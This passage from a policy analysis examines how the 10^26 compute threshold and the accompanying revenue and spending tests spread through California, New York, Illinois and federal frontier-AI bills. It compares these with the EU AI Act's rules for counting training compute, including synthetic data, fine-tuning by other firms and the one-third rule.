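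Although 10^26 had its critics, experts had also not agreed on another scoping test for a governor who wanted a frontier AI law in 2025. Even the working group thought compute might still be the most attractive measure of cost. In its comments on the group's draft, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, agreed that compute combined with other measures was preferable to tests based on the developer. It called compute imperfect but the best available fit for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold, and mostly emphasized making the definition easy to update.

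The lighter duties seem to be the strongest of these explanations, because they directly address one of the two objections in Newsom's veto. The law he later signed did not address the other.

### New York and Illinois

New York took the 10^26 threshold from California twice. The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 gained its frontier-model provisions in July, so that version was modeled on SB 1047, the California bill Newsom had vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum describes RAISE as "inspired by" SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the first version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute costs, though it referred to computational operations and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted in July that SB 53, Wiener's new bill,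 then had no dollar test like New York's.

After Newsom signed SB 53, the main question about RAISE was whether Governor Hochul would have it rewritten to resemble California's law. She did, through the March 2026 chapter amendment, which replaced New York's definitions with California's. When she signed the original bill in December, Hochul said the law would build on California's framework and create a common benchmark among the leading technology states. That is a reason to match California's definition, and it would have applied equally if California had chosen 10^25, so by this stage legislators could adopt the number without a view about which models were dangerous.

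The case that Illinois copied the threshold rests more on resemblance. SB 315's scoping tests match those in the other two states' laws, and coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the bill with those laws shortly before Governor Pritzker signed it, reports no separate argument for 10^26. Illinois legislators did depart from California by requiring independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so they were willing to change the template where they had their own view.

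Other states, including Michigan, have also had proposals. South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The number returns to Washington

In February 2026, Wiener told a conference in Washington that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a version of SB 53 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

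The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's rules for frontier models "closely track" those of California, New York and Illinois. The largest difference in scope was that the draft covered frontier developers only if their revenue exceeded $50 million, while the states apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. Obernolte and Trahan presented the draft as the start of a national conversation and stressed that such a policy would last only if both parties wrote it. The two parties may have found it easier to agree on definitions that three states had already accepted than on new ones, although the sponsors did not give this as a reason for choosing 10^26. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, displacing the laws whose definitions it borrowed.

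Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. Here the text itself gives strong evidence of copying. In the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier model is again one that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and several less obvious phrases match California's:

- A foundation model must meet the same three conditions, in the same order: training on a broad data set, generality of output, and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".
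- A frontier developer is one whose computing power meets "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, a roundabout expression that also appears in SB 53.
- The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" or other modification, a list that the California committee had added to SB 53 in July 2025.

Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at all of these independently. The House drafters changed the developer tests and gave the Commerce Department power to raise the compute threshold. But they left the starting figure at 10^26, in the same words Biden's order had used as a stopgap almost three years earlier.

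A federal threshold could also influence California's. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider federal thresholds and, within limits, to align its recommendations with any definition that federal law adopts, according to the statutory text on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. If Congress enacted California's 10^26 threshold, the department would therefore have a legal reason to recommend keeping it.

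## Why did the revenue and cost tests change when the compute number did not?

American drafters kept 10^26 from one bill to the next but changed the accompanying dollar test from training cost to revenue, and then to a mix of revenue and spending. The reasons sponsors and committee staff gave mostly concern small companies. Legislators could adjust a dollar figure to exempt these companies without making a new claim about which models were dangerous.

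### California moves from training cost to revenue

The $100 million cost test that Wiener added to SB 1047 in June 2024 addressed a common criticism of the bill. Critics expected that as the price of compute fell, a fixed threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A cost condition can raise the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. A run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. For an H100 chip performing about 10^15 operations per second, that means a rental price of $3.60 an hour. If the price then halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so its effective compute threshold would have doubled.

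The bill's text in AGORA required developers to calculate training cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips or a large discount therefore could not avoid the cost test by citing its lower expenses. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the state agency that could have changed the compute number had no power over the $100 million threshold, which rose only with inflation. The drafters thus expected to revise the compute number and keep the dollar figure, but later legislatures kept the compute number and changed the dollar figure.

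SB 53 had no dollar test until July 2025. On July 7, the AI developer Anthropic proposed transparency rules in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. Its example cutoffs were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an amendment with the revenue figure. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), credits the figure to Anthropic and says the test would keep the bill from burdening smaller startups. The amendment left out the spending figure, so a company with large investments and few sales would have had no duties under the bill.

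The $100 million figure lasted less than two months. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a summary of the bill as amended on September 2, puts it at $500 million. After the increase, the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other business groups still opposed the bill on September 9, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

The final bill also used revenue for a different purpose. The July version exempted developers with revenue below $100 million, while the enacted law gives developers below $500 million the lighter duties. A developer with $300 million in revenue therefore went from full duties to light ones, and a developer with $20 million went from none to light ones. The law came to cover more companies even though the revenue figure rose.

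### New York drops its cost tests

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set three cost thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million. A model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. The bill's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

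That is Gluck's reading of the bill. Cooley describes the $5 million as a minimum for any single frontier model. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a frontier model that was not distilled had to cost more than $100 million anyway.

Suppose a company spent $150 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling it into a small, cheap one. The first RAISE Act would have covered both. A company that spent only $8 million, all of it on distilling someone else's frontier model, would have fallen short of the $100 million total. The distillation clause therefore mainly extended the duties to smaller versions of a big developer's own models. These versions can matter a good deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller relative of o1, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

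The chapter amendment of March 2026 replaced all three cost figures and the distillation clause with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as narrowing the group of large frontier developers. The change does exclude laboratories with large training budgets and little revenue, but it can also add companies to the group. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 for $80 million would have fallen outside the first version but is a large frontier developer under the second. Gluck had pointed out in 2025 that the two states' tests might cover different companies.

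New York's revenue test also determines which companies pay for the regulator. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers must file a statement of their ownership every two years and share the operating costs of the state office that administers the law. Revenue is a reasonable measure for assigning those costs because it reflects a company's ability to pay, but it is a weaker measure of whether the company's models need a safety plan.

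Illinois then adopted the $500 million test as well. Since September 2025, the states have copied both the revenue figure and the 10^26 threshold, so most examples of the dollar figures changing while the compute number stayed fixed come from Congress or from before SB 53 passed.

### Congress adds a spending test

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, applied its $50 million revenue floor to every frontier developer. A startup that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but earned less than that would have had no duties under the draft, not even to report a dangerous incident.

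A month later, the FRONTIER Act dropped that floor from the definition of a frontier developer and moved the $50 million into the test for large frontier developers, alongside the condition of $1 billion in AI development spending. The test covers 36 months, so the revenue condition averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure, and the spending condition about $333 million. For the higher tier, the bill raises the revenue figure a hundredfold, to $5 billion, but the spending figure only tenfold, to $10 billion.

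AI companies have continued to propose their own tests. By August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer above the compute threshold could therefore be covered because of its spending, even if it had hardly any revenue. The proposal also changes the compute number to the European figure.

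### Why the dollar figures were easier to change

The compute number had a precedent, so committee staff in California could defend 10^26 by noting that it matched Biden's order or an earlier bill. The order had no developer test to match. SB 53's first revenue figure came from examples that Anthropic said it had discussed internally, and nobody had much reason to defend it when opponents wanted a higher one.

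Legislators can also judge a revenue threshold without technical help, by naming companies above and below it and asking whether the result seems fair. Few could say which models would no longer be covered if the compute threshold rose from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that generalist legislators will find it easier to follow changes in companies than changes in AI models.

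The revenue and spending tests probably also reduced some of the pressure to change the compute number. A legislator who feared that 10^26 would burden startups could ask for a higher revenue test instead of a higher compute number. Changing the dollar amounts did not help those who worried that dangerous models might be trained with less compute, because in the enacted laws and the FRONTIER Act, the revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have already passed the compute test.

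### What each test measures, and who escapes it

A training-cost test measures the size of one project. It closely resembles the compute threshold, since the cost is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation, and it misses the same cheaply trained models. Checking it requires a compute total and a fair price, and SB 1047 left both to the developer's reasonable assessment.

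Developers can also keep a total down by choosing what to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that they could game the rules if regulators counted only the final training run and ignored repeated computations and abandoned branches. The paper recommends counting the cost of preparing data and of any "teacher" model used for distillation, but not openly available resources. How the laws treat these items affects both the compute threshold and the cost test.

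Revenue is the easiest of the three measures to check. Companies already keep accounts of it, and publicly traded ones publish audited figures. But a company's revenue can have little to do with AI. The state laws count all revenue, including that of affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors might not be one, because investment isn't revenue. A developer that gives its models away might also fall outside the definition.

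Because the state tests use the previous calendar year's revenue, a laboratory whose sales rose sharply in February would keep its lighter duties until the following January. The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by checking the figures on the first day of each month, although its 36-month totals still take time to build up.

A spending test comes closer than a revenue test to measuring how much AI development a company does, and it can cover a laboratory that has not yet sold anything. It is harder to verify, because companies do not usually report AI development as a separate item. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A company cannot lower its total by spreading an expense over several years instead of recording it immediately. Accountants would still have to decide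 how much of a data center's cost to attribute to development if the same chips train models at night and serve customers during the day. A spending test also misses developers that build a capable model cheaply.

The EU has no developer test for its systemic-risk category, so low revenue does not keep a model out. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. When the Commission decides whether to add a model below the compute threshold to the category, it may consider the estimated training cost and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

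### Three companies with the same training bill

Three hypothetical companies have each trained one model above 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million. Company A is an established software business with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years. Company B relies on investors' money and has had $10 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years. Company C has begun to find customers, with $80 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same period.

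| Test | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost above $100 million (SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Annual revenue above $500 million (California, New York and Illinois) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion (FRONTIER Act) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| No developer test (EU) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

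California's SB 53 requires A to publish a frontier AI framework and gives C only the lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act would reverse the tiers, requiring a framework and a yearly audit from C but not from A.

Company B is the oddest case because it has spent more on AI than A and C together, yet it is a large frontier developer under neither law. Under the FRONTIER Act, B would have the same duties as C if not for the $50 million revenue condition. That condition does little to protect small businesses, because few of them spend $1 billion on AI in three years. It mainly benefits heavily funded laboratories with few sales so far, perhaps because they are still developing a first product.

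Anthropic's either-or test would treat B differently. B's spending averages exactly $1 billion a year, so it would pass in any year it spent more than that. A would pass if more than $500 million of its revenue came from AI. C would pass only if it spent more than half of its three-year total in one year.

The EU would cover all three, and some much smaller projects. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $150 million, one of 10^25 costs about $15 million at the same price per operation. A company with no revenue could therefore cross the EU threshold by spending a tenth of what A, B and C each spent.

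### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would give the developer test a much larger role. They propose entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the law applies and many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending means the clause would cover a well-funded new company before it had trained a model.

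They argue that some of the most serious dangers do not come from the properties of any single model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm from a careless developer and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's models. A developer might run dozens of small models together, or combine a capable model with a weaker one that has dangerous biological knowledge. A rule that applies only to individual models above a threshold could miss all of these.

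The paper compares AI to medicine and banking. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise many financial companies as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. On this view, AI is more like banking, since developers keep modifying their systems after release and users keep finding new ways to attack them.

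Company-wide duties would also avoid some arguments about definitions. A law that requires a report for each new model must define when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in any system they are building or running. Between reports, they would disclose decisions likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

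These arguments support company-wide duties more strongly than they support a spending test. A legislature could require protection against theft and sabotage from any developer that had trained a model above 10^26. The paper accepts that combining company-wide duties with a compute threshold would be a sensible intermediate step. It also mentions a test that combines 10^26 with a minimum level of annual spending, close to what the FRONTIER Act adopted a year later. But a mixed test keeps the main weakness of the compute threshold. A company could spend $10 billion a year on AI and have no duties, as long as each of its models stayed below 10^26.

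A separate argument for a spending test is that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the test less often. The dollar tests in American laws have changed frequently, but California raised its revenue figure to satisfy opponents, and New York changed its test to match California's. These changes are not good evidence against the argument, because they were not made in response to different companies reaching the frontier.

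One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries that each stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion, for instance through rules that treat companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

The reply is persuasive for subsidiaries, but it depends on careful drafting. New York's definition of an affiliate includes companies linked by control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it could leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix. A definition based on control also leaves out a start-up in which a large company has invested heavily without gaining control, even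 if the two work closely together.

A harder objection is that if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a test set at $1 billion would miss many of the companies whose models posed that risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a manageable number of companies can build such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can. They still expect the largest developers to need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear among those developers first.

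Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, questions how long the important developers will be easy to find. Regulators could focus on a few large companies because progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, which needed resources that outsiders could track. If developers find other ways to improve models, frontier work may spread to more organizations. That would weaken both a spending test and the compute threshold, since both assume that the most capable models are expensive to build.

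The California working group's objection to generic measures of company size applies less to AI spending than to total revenue, because a large company that does little AI work would not meet a spending threshold. But the group also thought dollar costs were harder to compare between developers than training compute. Two laboratories doing the same research could report quite different spending if one paid higher salaries or rented its chips at a higher price.

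By 2026, according to Lawfare, the executive branch was weighing a more ambitious form of company regulation, a self-regulatory organization for AI. This industry body's rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law, and members could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. It could write rules for a company's security and management as well as its models, but Congress or the supervising agency would still need a test to decide which companies had to join.

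## Do laws with the same number count the same thing?

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It also uses 2 × 10^25 to have an existing model write some of the training text. The total is 7, 9 or 11 × 10^25, depending on which of these activities the law counts, and only the highest total exceeds 10^26.

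Executive Order 14110 covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but had no rule on which operations to count, so a company could have defended either of the lower figures.

California's SB 53, as enacted, requires the total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The same sentence appears in *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment to New York's RAISE Act, and in *SB0315*, the final text of the Illinois act. The developer's total is therefore at least 9 × 10^25 in all three states. None of the three texts mentions model-written training data, the item that would take the total past 10^26.

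### What the EU includes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, extends this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training material that a model has produced).

The European Commission explains how to count training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

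Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^25 operations to generate 20 trillion tokens. A developer that kept a tenth of them would train on 2 trillion tokens but count the compute used to generate all 20 trillion. If the data were publicly accessible, none of that compute would count, because the Commission accepts that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower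 its total by publishing its synthetic data.

The guidelines also exclude several other kinds of compute. The state laws are silent on nearly all of them.

| Activity | EU, toward 10^25 | California, New York and Illinois, toward 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
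| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Counts | Not mentioned, though such a model may be a "preceding foundation model" |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
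| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission's approach resembles advice from outside experts. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended including compute by default and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. They also warned that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

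The guidelines treat everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on one model, so the developer can't reset the cumulative compute total by giving an updated version a new name. Developers must keep monitoring the total after release, although the recital covers only activities before deployment.

### Synthetic data under the state laws

A court or regulator could read SB 53's counting sentence in two ways, and the developer in the first example has trained a frontier model under only one of them. The sentence lists what the total "shall include". If that list is a minimum, other compute that went into the model can also count, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But the definition covers a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power, and in ordinary English, writing the training data comes before training. On that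 reading, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not covered.

The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural, since the items on the list are all forms of training, but it could make the count depend awkwardly on terminology. For example, a common way to improve a model is to have it write many answers to a question, keep the best and train on those. One engineer might call this synthetic data generation and another a simple form of reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, the compute used to write the answers might count under one label but not the other. In the EU it would count either way, unless the answers were public.

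The EU's broader rule doesn't change the outcome in this example, because pre-training alone took seven times the European threshold. It would matter for a model a tenth of the size, with 9 × 10^24 operations of training and 2 × 10^24 of synthetic data generation, because only the total exceeds 10^25.

Distillation raises a similar problem. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that California may need to count the compute used to train the teacher model. Otherwise a developer could train a very large model and release only a smaller one distilled from it, which might be nearly as capable but fall below the threshold.

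This would let a developer avoid only some of SB 53's requirements. A teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations is itself a frontier model, even if it is never released, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using such models internally. But a transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a frontier model, so the public might get no report on the smaller model that people use. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training toward the smaller model's total either, but it does count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, which is usually much less.

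### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods for estimating training compute and let developers choose between them. The first uses records of the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips (not the number of parameters), L is how many seconds they ran, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilization, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

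For example, a developer might run 20,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The guidelines give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the total is:

20,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is close to the 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training in the first example. Utilization is often the least certain of the four figures. At 50 percent utilization instead of 40, the same chips would have performed about 8.5 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

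The second method starts from the model's architecture. The developer works out how many operations the model needs to process a piece of training data and adjust its parameters, then multiplies by the number of times it did this during training. For standard large language models, the total comes to 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 23 trillion training tokens would take 6.9 × 10^25 operations. Developers can use the two methods to check each other.

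Estimates based on hardware and on the architecture formula can also disagree. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. A crude hardware estimate may include these extra operations because the chips perform them, but the architecture formula and the guidelines both exclude them. The formula also ignores some of the computation that relates distant parts of a text, so it can underestimate the compute for models trained on very long documents.

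Whichever method a developer uses, every operation counts the same at any numerical precision. Chips can perform low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it may finish training sooner, but the total number of operations stays the same.

The guidelines require developers to document their assumptions and give an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is wide enough to change the result in close cases. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25, and so believe it was under the European threshold. The same margin around the 9 × 10^25 in the first example would run from 6.3 × 10^25 to almost 1.2 × 10^26, a wider range than the difference in dispute over synthetic data. The state definitions give no method or margin of error.

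### When the developer must report

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before they meet the threshold, because the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks start from the estimate, possibly months before there is a model to test.

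A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the model's training compute. If it planned a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later decided to add 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, it would have two weeks to notify from when it knew the new total of 1.1 × 10^25. The notification must state the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer reached it.

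California's law also applies from the start of training, but the documents it requires reveal little about the count. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but it doesn't have to give training compute. New York requires the same list. Large frontier developers must also file a statement there giving their ownership, addresses and contacts, but it doesn't have to include compute either. An outsider who suspected that a developer had left synthetic data out of its total would find no figure to check in these documents.

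### Training another company's model further

The counting rules become harder to apply when two companies train the same model one after the other. In the second example, one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it. An unrelated company then trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations. Training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used more than 10^26.

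California's text quite clearly makes the finished model a frontier model. The compute total includes the original training run and the developer's modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and the text does not require the earlier model to be the developer's own. Gluck also reads the California and New York definitions as covering cumulative compute. Curl considers whether a company that fine-tunes an openly available model should count that model's training compute, and concludes that the statute "seems to say yes".

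Most of the duties fall on frontier developers, and it is less certain that the second firm is one. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the model definition's technical specifications. On a literal reading, the firm does not qualify, because it has used only 2 × 10^25 operations. Curl does not discuss this phrase.

There is a reasonable opposing argument that a firm takes on a model's whole compute total when it takes on the model. The counting sentence in the technical specifications adds the original run to the total. The words "intends to use" may be there only to cover developers whose training is still under way, rather than to separate one company's compute from another's.

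The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because the phrase refers to what "the person" has used. Oddly, though, it would make the finished model a frontier model with no frontier developer, because the original company stopped at 9 × 10^25 and the second firm added only 2 × 10^25. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report for it or report an incident involving it.

The cumulative reading could instead cover too many companies. If an openly available model already exceeded 10^26, anyone who fine-tuned it, even slightly, might become a frontier developer. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and could be covered for adapting one to customer service. But ignoring the original compute would leave out companies such as Cursor and Harvey if they built products with near-frontier capabilities by fine-tuning other developers' models. Curl suggests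 counting the cumulative total but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. That is sensible, although the difficulty would then be deciding what counts as a substantial business rather than how to count compute.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover the firm in the second example, because it also performs 2 × 10^25 operations of further training.

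New York and Illinois share California's counting sentence but differ in ways that could affect the answer. New York defines a frontier developer in the same words as California, but it defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". If the two companies had planned the work together, New York could try to treat them as one developer that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording drops the reference to what the person has used, so it fits the cumulative reading a little better. A Senate amendment on the Illinois General Assembly's website would have excluded the original developer when an unaffiliated person modified a frontier model, and included the person who modified it if that person met the definition. The definition in the final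 act omits these provisions, which still would not have settled whose compute counted.

SB 1047's separate fine-tuning threshold would have avoided part of this uncertainty, but SB 53 has no rule for dividing responsibility between two companies.

### The EU's one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines use a ratio for the same situation. A company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, meaning the company responsible for it under the Act, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The firm in the second example used 2 × 10^25, about 22 percent of the original's 9 × 10^25, so it does not become a provider. The original company remains responsible for its own model, which is far above the European threshold.

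The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would cover small changes to large models but miss large changes to small ones. The Commission expects that a company using more than a third of the original compute will change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. Few modifications are that large today, and the guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

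The answer changes if the firm cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm's 2 × 10^25 is six times as much, so the firm would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rules stricter for companies that build on its model, unless they can estimate it.

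If the firm fine-tuned the model through the original company's online service and never held the weights, the Commission might treat the original company as the one that modified it. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, with control of the weights as an important factor.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another added 2.5 × 10^24, slightly less than a third of the original amount, the finished model would have taken 1.05 × 10^25. But the first company's model would have been below the threshold, and the second company would not become a provider. This can happen only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and the Commission could still act because the ratio is indicative, not a fixed limit. On the literal reading of SB 53, California's gap is much wider because it includes every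 model that two companies bring above 10^26 without either using that much alone.

### A presumption in the EU, a definition in the states

Under Article 52, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can still argue, along with its notification, that the EU's systemic-risk category should not apply. The main argument available is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" because it does not match the most advanced models. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the model's design and training data.

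A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations falls further behind the most advanced models as they improve. Because it is compared with those models, its developer's case gets stronger even if the threshold doesn't change. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25, along with other evidence of its capabilities.

A developer cannot escape the category by showing that it has added safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments, and they end when it informs the developer that it has accepted them. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and give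 it a chance to respond.

In the EU, a developer whose model narrowly exceeds the threshold can still argue about its capabilities. The state laws have no such procedure, and their definition doesn't consider capabilities, so a developer can dispute only the count. Counting rules therefore matter more in the states than in the EU. Yet the states wrote only one sentence about counting, while the Commission wrote an annex with formulas, exclusions and worked examples.

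### The 10^23 indicator and the Code of Practice

The EU also uses a lower compute threshold to help decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's indicator is training compute above 10^23 operations combined with the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, including keeping technical documentation, following a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

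The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose AI models is weaker than the presumption at 10^25. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is outside the category because it does one narrow job, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be inside it. The European Commission's consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains that several of the models behind that figure were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

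To support the new figure, the guidelines estimate the training compute of eight models with around a billion parameters, which ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, took more compute than the largest, with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

The EU counts compute differently at its two thresholds. To determine whether a model reaches 10^23, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. They use the broader cumulative count to check whether a model has reached 10^25.

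The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that describes how companies can comply with the AI Act, and it adds no threshold of its own. The Act determines which models are covered, and the guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The code's systemic-risk measures correspond to duties in Article 55, which apply only to models in the systemic-risk category. If the Commission changed the 10^25 threshold, those measures would apply to a different set of models without any edit to the code.

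## Does a fixed compute number still pick out the most dangerous models?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It put only two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. It thought another 22 models fell below 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out. Epoch counted versions built on the same large training run as one model, so the number of products above 10^25 was higher.

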